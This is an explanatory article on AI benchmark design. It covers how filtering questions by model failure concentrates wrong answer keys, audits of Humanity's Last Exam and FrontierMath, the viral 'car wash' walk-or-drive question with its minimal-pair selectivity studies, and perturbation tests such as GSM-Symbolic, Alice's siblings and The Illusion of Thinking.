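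These results concern an algorithm that filters existing questions. Phang and colleagues' conclusions about questions that people write against a model are tentative, because their only data, from *Adversarial NLI* and *Beat the AI*, involved few filter models. They found that RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two rounds in which people wrote questions against it, while most of the other models scored near chance.

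*Humanity's Last Exam* may have a similar bias. In its first results table, o3-mini, which played no part in choosing the questions, scored 13.4%, while o1, which helped choose them, scored 8.0%. Some of that difference could come from the selection rather than from ability, although the two scores are not quite comparable because o3-mini answered only the text questions. Phang and colleagues advise testing a wide range of models and never judging a set's difficulty by the scores of the model that filtered it.

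Luck affects the filter as well. If a model can solve a question half the time, the question enters the set only when the model happens to fail. When the model tries again, it should do better on average than it did during selection. The Leipzig results fit this. GPT-5.5 got 44% of the questions right at the time of submission and 52% across 2,000 later runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 15% to 20%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 13% to 15%. Another company carried out the later runs, so differences in settings could also have contributed.

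*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested how well models learn from questions written to fool a model. In a large randomized study, some crowdworkers wrote such questions and others wrote ordinary ones. Training on the adversarial questions helped models with other adversarial sets but made them worse on questions from different sources. People sometimes cite this result against model-in-the-loop test sets, but the study was about training. It is a reason for caution about using stumping prompts to teach a model. It does not show that a test made of them ranks models wrongly, because questions that are poor training data can still test models fairly.

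### Why the filter concentrates wrong answer keys

Suppose experts submit 2,000 questions, and 100 of them (5%) have a wrong answer key. The filter model correctly answers 80% of the 1,900 sound questions, so 1,520 drop out and 380 remain. On the other 100, it gives either the true answer or a wrong one, and we assume its wrong answers never match the writer's. None of its answers then match the key, so all 100 questions stay in. The test set now has 480 questions, and 100 of them, about 21%, have a wrong key.

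More generally, let *e* be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key and *a* the model's accuracy on sound ones. A share *e* of the submissions gets through because the key is wrong, and a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*) gets through because the model fails a sound question. The share of wrong keys among the questions kept is therefore

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*))

With 5% wrong keys among the submissions, the formula gives the following results.

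| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept, of 1,900 | Wrong keys kept, of 100 | Share of wrong keys in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,900 | 100 | 5% |
| 50% | 950 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 80% | 380 | 100 | 21% |
| 95% | 95 | 100 | 51% |

The writers are equally careful in every row, and only the strength of the model changes. With a strong enough model, most of the "hard" questions are wrong. The filter is even harsher if a project requires several models to all fail, because *a* is then the chance that at least one of them solves a sound question.

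The result is somewhat too pessimistic because it assumes that models never match a wrong key. If the question's writer has fallen for a common misconception, a model may well have learned the same one. Its answer then matches the key, and the bad question drops out. In a multiple-choice question, a model can also pick the wrongly keyed option by chance. On the other hand, the formula leaves out ambiguous questions, which have much the same effect as wrong keys.

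Letting writers reword questions until the models fail makes the problem worse. Someone with a sound question may have to revise it repeatedly and may give up, while a writer with a wrong answer key usually succeeds on the first attempt and has no reason to recheck the question.

Good validation can repair the damage, but it has to be very good. If reviewers catch a share *r* of the wrong keys and reject no sound questions, the share that remains is

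*e*(1 − *r*) / (*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*))

This equals the original *e* only when *r* = *a*. If a model solves 95% of sound questions, the reviewers must find 95% of the wrong keys just to return to the writers' original error rate. The questions were chosen for being difficult, and a five-minute limit on checking the solution is unlikely to be enough.

The Leipzig rule is less strict because it rejects a sound question only if four or five of the models solve it. Many questions that some models can answer therefore stay in, so questions with wrong answer keys make up a smaller share of the test set.

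### What the audits found

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, concluded that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* had answers that conflicted directly with published research. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, writes that FutureHouse evaluated 321 questions using its own agent and independent experts. The published literature supported about half of the answers, and roughly another fifth depended on interpretation.

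One of FutureHouse's examples asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer is oganesson. Researchers have only ever made a few atoms of this element, theory predicts that it would be a solid, and reviews of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that knew the subject would probably answer radon and be marked wrong. FutureHouse blamed the rule that models had to fail, which it thought had encouraged trick questions that confused both writers and reviewers. It released a smaller set of checked questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

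Phan and colleagues had run their own audits before the release. Experts examined two samples of 300 questions, and the original question writers could reply. After the first sample, the team removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused trouble. They used the second to estimate that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. After FutureHouse's report, they reviewed only biology, chemistry and health questions and found about 18% disagreement. That figure rose to 25%, close to what FutureHouse had found, if a single dissenting expert was enough to mark a question as bad. In several cases one reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a paper from decades earlier, that the others had missed.

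This is a fair objection to treating every conflict with the literature as a mistake. The makers also point out that some questions draw on the contributors' own experiments, which outsiders would struggle to confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. But these defences are hard to reconcile with their claim that every question has a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If a qualified reader cannot confirm the answer key, a model that gives a different answer has not clearly failed. The makers announced HLE-Rolling, a version they planned to update as people reported problems.

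Even careful experts who are right about 95% of the time could have produced these error rates. About 13,000 of some 70,000 attempted questions, or 19%, got past the models. If 18% of those 13,000 had a wrong key, the wrong keys made up about 3.3% of all attempts. At 29%, they made up 5.4%. This estimate is rough because it ignores later review, counts reworded questions more than once, and applies a figure from a few subjects to the whole set.

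A team from the Chinese company Alibaba later reviewed all 2,500 questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) approved 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. More than the approved 27% may have had correct original keys, because the team also repaired the writers' worked solutions, and a question with a correct answer and a flawed solution could count as revised. Many of the uncertain questions were in fields such as the humanities and engineering, where the team often could not establish whether an answer was right.

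Still, some of the corrections were clear. One item described a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, and asked where the damage was. The original answer was the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, which contains the cells where the nerve begins.

On text questions whose wording or answer the team had changed, the tested models scored between 8% and 20% before the changes and between 43% and 52% after. Their scores across all the text questions rose by 8 to 12 points. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, dividing this overall gain by the gain on the changed questions suggests that the team changed about a quarter of the text questions.

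Part of the improvement may come from how the team looked for errors. If several strong models all failed a question, that could prompt experts to recheck it, and models also proposed some of the repairs, though experts made the final decisions. This kind of audit is good at finding answer keys that differ from the models' answers. It is less likely to find a wrong key that matches them, so its corrections will tend to raise scores. The same happened on a small scale in Leipzig. An AI-assisted first review flagged 16 possible problems and led to the removal of three questions. The writers then corrected four more answers, changing three of them to the ones GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

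FrontierMath also needed many corrections, though by its makers' description its questions were not chosen because models failed them. The research group Epoch AI developed this set of difficult mathematics problems with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of these findings were probably valid. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) put the share of problems with errors at 42%. The group corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12.

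| Test set | Which questions the models let through | What the checks found |
|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | Exact-answer questions that every model failed, and multiple-choice questions that at most one solved | Expert disagreement with 15.4% of the public set, and conflict with the literature in 29% of text-only chemistry and biology questions |
| Benchmarks in Leipzig | Questions that at most three of five models solved | 16 possible problems, three questions removed, four more answers corrected |
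| FrontierMath | No such rule in Epoch AI's description | Errors in 42% of problems |

The organisers of First Proof, a set of unpublished research problems, also screened their problems against models.

The percentages in the table measure different things, and the 42% for FrontierMath covers all errors, not only wrong answer keys. The FrontierMath figure still shows that a high error rate does not prove that a filter caused the errors. Problems that take a specialist hours or days are hard to check, whoever chooses them. The hardest problems did not have a higher error rate than the others. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the top tier (38%) and 43% of the rest.

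The errors had a limited effect on comparisons between models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the corrections while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The models that Zhai and colleagues tested also kept their order, apart from a tie that the corrections broke. A wrong answer key usually lowers every good model's score by the same amount. Selecting questions that one particular model fails lowers that model's score more than the others', which is why Phang and colleagues found that such selection could change the rankings. Wrong keys distort rankings far less than they distort claims about what models cannot do, such as that they fail 60% of expert questions.

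Errors in the answer key also matter more as models improve, even on a set that nobody filtered. The calculation for kept questions also applies to the questions a model fails on a finished test. If 5% of the keys are wrong and the model solves 95% of the sound items, about half of its apparent failures are errors in the key. For this reason, the Leipzig organisers asked the writers to recheck every question still unsolved after the third stage. In another case, checkers found 16 faulty keys among 99 physics items.

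## The car wash question, from joke to controlled test

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin wrote that he had told four chat assistants "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and asked "Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on the technology forum Hacker News.

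Four days later Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one gateway, published its own test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026). Wunderlich put the question to 53 models with no other instructions, making each choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. The 11 right answers that TechRider reported came from this first round. He then asked each model ten more times. Thirty-three never chose driving, and only five chose it every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4.

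The two results agree, although Wunderlich presents the second as worse than the first. The success rates from the ten runs imply that a single run of all 53 models should produce about 10.6 right answers, and he got 11. But the single run could not show which models were reliable. Perplexity's Sonar was among the eleven, then failed all ten later runs. In the single run, it had argued that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy, so a 50-metre drive pollutes less. In the later runs it made much the same argument but recommended walking. Even ten right answers are a small sample, since a model that is right 74% of the time would get all ten right about one time in twenty.

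Opper also had Rapidata, which collects human feedback, ask 10,000 people the question with the same two options. Driving was the choice of 71.5%, fewer than Wunderlich had expected. Seven of the models did better, and GPT-5, with seven out of ten, did about as well. But each person answered only once, while a model's score is the share of its repeated attempts that were right, so the human figure doesn't mean that a typical person would choose walking three times in ten.

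Opper has a commercial interest here, because the article recommends the company's software as part of the remedy. But Opper released the data from every run.

### Is it a fair question?

The question doesn't say where the car is, and if it is already at the car wash, walking is right. Someone whose car is at home would hardly need to ask, so a listener who assumes the question is sincere may look for a reading in which asking makes sense. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a critic who called it a "stupid and unclear example".

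The models' reasons only slightly support this objection. Nearly all the wrong answers in Opper's test were about the short distance, the fuel saved or the environment, not where the car might be. One exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Wunderlich objects that the car is at home, but the question never says so.

Jo tested the objection more directly, using a car wash 100 metres away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving in 20 attempts when given only the question. When the instructions added that the user was at home and had a Honda Civic parked in the driveway, it recommended driving in 6 of 20. Adding these details helped, but their absence cannot explain most of the failures.

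IBM also quotes two of its researchers. Chris Hay attributes the failures mainly to smaller models and to models with their "thinking" switched off. That fits some of Opper's results, but Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice in ten runs. Marina Danilevsky says the trick no longer works because models have learned it from Reddit. That is too sweeping, since 37 of 50 models still chose walking in a later, undated poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters*. In Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 8,500 meters*, 44 of 46 chose driving. The car has to be at the car wash in both cases, so many of the models were probably deciding by distance.

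### A prompt that fixed the answer, and one that undid the fix

Jo came to the question through InterviewMate, a system that coaches people during job interviews. Its instructions to the model included STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result), a framework job candidates use to structure answers. Jo tested STAR and the system's other components, separately and together, on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Instructions given with the question | "Drive", out of 20 |
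|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| Adviser, with STAR | 17 |
| Adviser, with STAR and the facts | 19 |
| All of these, with further background | 20 |

The Task step seems to have mattered most. In all 17 successes with STAR alone, the model described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task as getting the person there. Once the text contains a task about moving the car, "drive" is the natural continuation.

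A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), gave the short STAR prompt to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 100 attempts. The paper then used the product's real instructions, which contained the same STAR steps among more than 60 lines about style, word counts and the candidate's background. The model was right in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

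Jo's explanation is that lines such as "Lead with specifics" push the model to state its conclusion before it has worked through the steps. In one trial outside the main experiment, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through STAR, noted that the car had to get there, and ended by recommending driving. This trial may not be typical, because in the condition where the model never answered correctly, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be there, even after the conclusion. The long prompt also asked the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30–60 words, and either instruction could have contributed to the wrong answers.

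The follow-up also lacks a run of Sonnet 4.6 with no instructions, so the perfect score doesn't show how much STAR helped the newer model. The two studies do establish that a fix that works in a short prompt can fail in a long one. Jo withdrew the first study's suggestion that its results validated InterviewMate's design.

### Why "drive" is an ambiguous answer

All of these tests count "drive" as a success. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could give this answer for two different reasons. It might take into account that the car has to be at the car wash, or it might favour driving whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive, perhaps because driving seems the safer advice.

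Changing the errand separates a model that considers whether the car is needed from one that simply favours driving. Both would answer the original question correctly. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the car can stay at home, so the first model should switch to walking, while the second will still choose driving.

The same doubt applies to Opper's human baseline. Nobody asked the 10,000 people about a gift card, so some of the 71.5% may have pressed "drive" without thinking about where the car was.

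Li and colleagues call the unstated requirement a hidden constraint. The version of a question in which it applies is Active, and the version in which one changed fact makes it irrelevant is Removed. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that a model chooses the action the constraint calls for (here, driving) in the Active version, and *p*<sub>R</sub> the probability that it chooses the same action in the Removed version. Selectivity is the difference:

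S = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

A model that always drives when it should and never when it needn't has a selectivity of 1. One that always drives scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that tosses a coin. To put selectivity on the familiar scale of accuracy, Li and colleagues average the success rates on the two versions:

balanced accuracy = ½(*p*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>R</sub>)) = (1 + S)/2

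Ordinary accuracy is *p*<sub>A</sub>. The difference between ordinary and balanced accuracy is ½(*p*<sub>R</sub> − (1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)), half the difference between the two error rates. Ordinary accuracy therefore overstates the performance of a model that applies the constraint needlessly more often than it misses it.

### Moving the car wash further away

Li and colleagues first examined the car wash question itself on seven models whose weights are public, which allowed them to read off exact probabilities. They followed each question with the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word:

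*s* = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. They computed it at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and again for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

In all seven models, the score for the car wash fell as the distance grew, following much the same curve as the score for coffee (the correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.97). If the need for the car determined the answer, the score would stay flat and below zero at every distance. The need for the car instead lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount. Six models favoured walking in all six wordings of the car wash question until the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, when they switched to driving.

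OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away by about 100 to 1, and to a car wash at the same distance by about 15 to 1. The larger GPT-OSS-120B favoured walking to the coffee shop by only 2.5 to 1, and favoured driving to the car wash by 8 to 1. The constraint pushed both models towards driving, but only the larger one had a weak enough initial preference for walking to switch. The constraint had the largest average effect on Qwen3-4B, but that model still favoured walking every time because its initial preference for walking was even stronger.

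The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first, which may have affected these scores a good deal. In Opper's test, which used slightly different wording and let models give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B was right in only one of ten runs.

Li and colleagues found similar curves for a petrol station and a tyre shop. The tyre shop is a doubtful test because they count driving there on a flat tyre as correct, but elsewhere list driving on a flat tyre as something a hidden constraint rules out. They also varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, and the distance someone would have to carry a heavy purchase. The curves again had similar shapes, but the constraint had a strong enough effect that most models were right at every price and distance. The car wash question is difficult partly because a short distance is such a strong reason to walk.

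### Five hundred everyday questions

To see how widely models make this mistake, the team wrote 500 prompts, called the Heuristic Override Benchmark. Each of the main scenarios sets a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, against one of five kinds of constraint. The car wash question has a presence constraint, because the car has to be at the destination. In the other four kinds, the chosen means can't do the job, a precondition isn't met, the business doesn't offer the service, or a required step or opening time prevents the plan from working.

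Fourteen models averaged 84.2% on the 142 basic questions in which the constraint applied. They averaged 61.5% on presence constraints, the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models, and 82% to 93% on the other kinds. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, average accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one.

The set also has versions without the constraint, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on those. This is consistent with some of their right answers coming from a habit of choosing the cautious option. But the two versions usually differed in more than the constraint. Their lengths differed by about ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 audited pairs were close enough to count as minimal pairs.

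### One hundred minimal pairs

Li and colleagues therefore built a second set, CORE-100, entirely from minimal pairs. One pair replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. Claude drafted the scenarios, and five human raters judged each version to decide the answers. A scenario entered the set only if at least four raters agreed on the better action in both versions and two auditors confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. Of the 141 candidates, 100 were included. One rejected question was about treating a swimming pool with household bleach, which can in fact be used for this.

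In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times, choosing between two labelled options. The table compares six of the models with the raters.

| | *p*<sub>A</sub> | *p*<sub>R</sub> | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Rank by *p*<sub>A</sub> | Rank by balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 5 | 2 |
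| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 10 | 10 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0.933 | – | – |

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models with a perfect record in Opper's test, was also perfect here whenever the constraint applied, so an ordinary benchmark would rank it first. But it also chose the constraint's action 18% of the time when the constraint did not apply. Its selectivity is therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed the constraint slightly more often but was less likely to act on it when it did not apply. Its selectivity is 0.99 − 0.12 = 0.87 and its balanced accuracy is about 0.94, which puts it first and Opus fourth.

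The order of the leading models is uncertain. Their 95% intervals for selectivity overlap, at 0.82 to 0.92 for V4 Pro and 0.74 to 0.89 for Opus, so a different hundred scenarios might change the order. The evidence that ordinary accuracy overstates performance is much stronger. It did so for all ten models, by 4 to 11 points, and each difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

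Presence constraints were again the hardest. Pooled over the models, *p*<sub>A</sub> was 0.73 for these and at least 0.92 for every other kind. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all the presence scenarios right, while GPT-5.4 got 47%, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem is true of GPT-5.4 but not of the other two. There were only 16 presence scenarios, and the team describes the breakdown by constraint type as exploratory.

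Only V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, but the raters' score is inflated because their answers determined which scenarios were kept. If at least four out of five raters must choose the expected action in each version, *p*<sub>A</sub> can't fall below 0.8 or *p*<sub>R</sub> rise above 0.2, so human selectivity must be at least 0.6 for any scenarios. The raters were also trained and paid. A fairer comparison would need people who had no part in choosing the scenarios.

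### Fixes and a grader that fail on pairs

Jo tried STAR only on a question whose right answer is "drive", so a prompt that made a model always recommend driving would have looked just as good. Li and colleagues tested three similar prompts on both questions in each of their pairs. One asked for step-by-step thinking, another for a list of the conditions the goal requires, and the third for a breakdown of the goal into steps or resources. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and model, only the goal breakdown on DeepSeek R1 reliably improved selectivity, by just 0.04.

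Listing the conditions left GPT-5.4's Active accuracy almost unchanged but made it apply absent constraints 5 points more often. A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. This prompt lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53 but barely changed its accuracy on the Active questions, so a test made only of those questions would not have shown the drop.

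These results don't refute Jo's. Three of the four models already had Active accuracies above 90%, whereas Sonnet 4.5 began at zero on the car wash question and had far more room to improve. The results also don't settle whether listing conditions helps GPT-5.4, because the same prompt had improved its results on both the Active and Removed questions of the 500-prompt set. Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the disagreement to any single difference in pairing, format or scoring.

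Their test of an automated judge had a clearer outcome. They asked GPT-5.4 to grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. It graded every one correctly when given only the question, the right answer and the response. When they added the same note describing the constraint to both versions of each scenario, the judge marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong. The error came from the instructions, because the note was false for those questions, but anyone grading pairs could easily take the same shortcut. A model that correctly drops a constraint would then look like one that never does.

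### A larger collection of traps

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) presents 1,145 questions inspired by the same failure. Wu and colleagues call this failure salience bias, meaning that prominent details draw a model into a calculation while it overlooks what the task requires. The questions add numbers to an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The right response is to point out the problem instead of producing a plan.

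The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this on 54.8% of the questions, and eight models scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't show how common the failure is in everyday use, because the team kept questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote those it had passed.

More interestingly, Wu and colleagues found that models often mentioned the problem and carried on regardless. GLM-5.1 did so on 44% of all questions. They also report that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a trap, but that figure excludes cases in which it recognised the trap and refused. Including those cases lowers it to about 56%.

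The team then took cases in which four of the models had noticed a problem but complied, and asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the responses were correct. This is good evidence that the models could state the fact but had failed to apply it. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Opper's test mentioned that one might need to drive the car into the wash, then chose walking.

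Wu and colleagues also report that a short instruction to check whether a task is feasible made two models much better at avoiding traps. Li and colleagues found hardly any benefit from comparable prompts, but the two results are compatible. Every question in the trap set has something wrong with it, so the models could have improved by objecting more often, whether or not they had spotted the problem. GPT-3's "Nonsense" replies raised the same doubt. Testing the models on matching questions in which the plan works, such as carrying water in a ladle, would help show whether this explains the gain.

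### What the answers reveal about the process

Li and colleagues describe their claims as behavioural. When they say a model is right for the wrong reason, they mean only that it gets the Active question right and the Removed one wrong. The distance curves also relate the question to the answer and don't identify any mechanism inside the model. As a next step, the team suggests examining models' internal activity on minimal pairs.

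Some of their wording goes further. They say that accuracy on the car wash question alone would make GPT-OSS-120B look like "a constraint reasoner", implying that it isn't one. But in their data it favours walking to a coffee shop up to 200 metres away and driving to a car wash at the same distance, a switch that counts towards selectivity. They doubt it because its preference for driving strengthens with distance instead of staying constant. A person who knew that the car had to be there might also feel surer about driving if the car wash were 10 kilometres away.

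## Changing familiar problems to separate reasoning from recall

Moving the car wash from 50 metres to several kilometres away doesn't change the reason for driving there, but it changed many models' answers. Researchers use the same idea to find out whether a model solves a problem by a general method or recalls a similar text. If it has a method, changes that leave the method intact should make no difference. If it is recalling a text, its score should fall, because the new version resembles that text less. (A minimal pair does the opposite, by changing the one fact that should alter the answer.)

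Different changes to a familiar problem test for different shortcuts, because recall can be more or less specific. Suppose a model has often seen a question about Anna, who has 3 apples and buys 4 more. If it has only memorised the question and the answer 7, it will fail when the question is about Omar, who has 5 pears and buys 8. If it has learned to add any two numbers in a story about fruit, it will answer the question about Omar correctly and fail only when he gives some pears away.

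| Change | Example | Shortcut that a steady score makes unlikely | Other reasons for a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Omar's pears instead of Anna's apples | Memorising the question and its answer | The new numbers are harder to work with |
| An irrelevant clause | Four of the eggs are brown | Using every number in the question | The clause looks like a hint |
| A changed rule | Addition in base nine | Applying the usual rule regardless | The new rule is less practised |
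| Greater size | A puzzle with 8 disks instead of 5 | Memorising the solutions to small puzzles | A longer answer has more places to slip |

A steady score says little about other shortcuts, and a lower one always leaves the last column to deal with.

### Changed rules and extra clauses

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks. For example, they asked GPT-4 and other models to add in base nine, where 35 + 46 is 82 instead of 81 because each column carries at nine. They used separate questions to check that the models understood the new rules. The models could do some of the changed tasks, but did consistently worse than on the usual versions.

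This is good evidence that familiarity with the usual version raised the models' scores, but weaker evidence that they were reciting, because most people who understand how carrying works would also be slower and less accurate in base nine.

A year later, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates that a program could fill with new names and numbers. They also added clauses that looked relevant but weren't. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and the question mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. The extra clauses lowered the models' accuracy by up to 65%. Accuracy also fell for o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model, though by less than for most.

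Changing the names and numbers hurt performance much less. Critics of the study have pointed out that GPT-4o, a strong model of the time, handled those versions well.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

One of those critics had found a much simpler problem on which strong models did fail. Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked dozens of models four versions of this question, at least 30 times for each combination of version and prompt type.

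| Version | Alice's siblings, in the order given | Right answer | Last number plus one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 | 2 |

Over 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 was right almost every time on version 4 and almost never on version 3. Asking it to think carefully, or to give only the answer, did not remove this difference, which is hidden by its 48% average over all four versions. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%. Most other conventional models stayed below 40%, and many never got the question right. Wrong answers often came with a confident and persuasive explanation. Some of the weaker models' right answers came from several mistakes that cancelled out, and the team did not count those as correct.

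Three control problems kept the opening and changed the question. The first question was how many brothers Alice's sister has, which only requires repeating a number from the text. The second was how many siblings Alice has, which is a simple sum. The third was how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original question because Alice is a girl too. Models that had scored close to zero on the original did well on all three, and the swings mostly disappeared. The models could evidently read the numbers, add them, and recognise that Alice is a girl, so a lack of these skills does not explain the failures.

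The controls do not identify the cause, though. Nezhurina and colleagues describe the four versions as differing only in their numbers, but the order of brothers and sisters also changes. The last column of the table gives the answers of an imaginary model that adds one to whichever number comes last. It would get versions 1 and 4 right and the other two wrong, which fits GPT-4's results on versions 3 and 4. GPT-4 may have done something different, but the third control, the closest to the original, always mentions the sisters first, so it can't show whether a model uses such a rule. Whatever the cause, a model that could reliably apply a general method would still answer correctly after either change.

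The first report of these results, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), called them a "complete reasoning breakdown" in its title. The journal version uses "generalization deficits" instead and reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus sometimes reasoned correctly from start to finish.

Reasoning models did better. To reduce the risk that the models had seen the problem in training, the team gave them newer versions, including one in which the siblings become male and female friends who all know each other. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on that version, far above the conventional DeepSeek-V3, but its score still varied widely with the numbers used in the problem. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's written reasoning, had scored 73% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, but it scored 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged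 above 70% on the newer problems, including two harder ones, and their scores varied only slightly with the numbers. The most recent of the study's main models was o3-mini, from January 2025.

### Bigger puzzles and *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known test that enlarges familiar problems also came from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers swap sides. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own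 agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers per model for each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On small puzzles, the ordinary versions of Claude and DeepSeek did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles. Both scored close to zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks in Tower of Hanoi. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write out less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying an algorithm made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

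### Which objections held

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. Among other objections, he correctly pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the original study had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves those sizes out, though it describes them only as less suitable for testing planning.

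Shojaee and colleagues say that their conclusion about River Crossing still holds, because the models they tested failed even with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. But in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, only solvable versions, ten times each. It had little trouble when the boat held two, which includes the three-pair puzzle. When the boat held four, it reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and nearly 200 crossings. It did much worse with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

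If the boat holds four, the puzzle is long but not difficult. Two actor-agent pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Every actor is always with their own agent. With five pairs and a boat that holds three, few moves are safe and there is no such routine.

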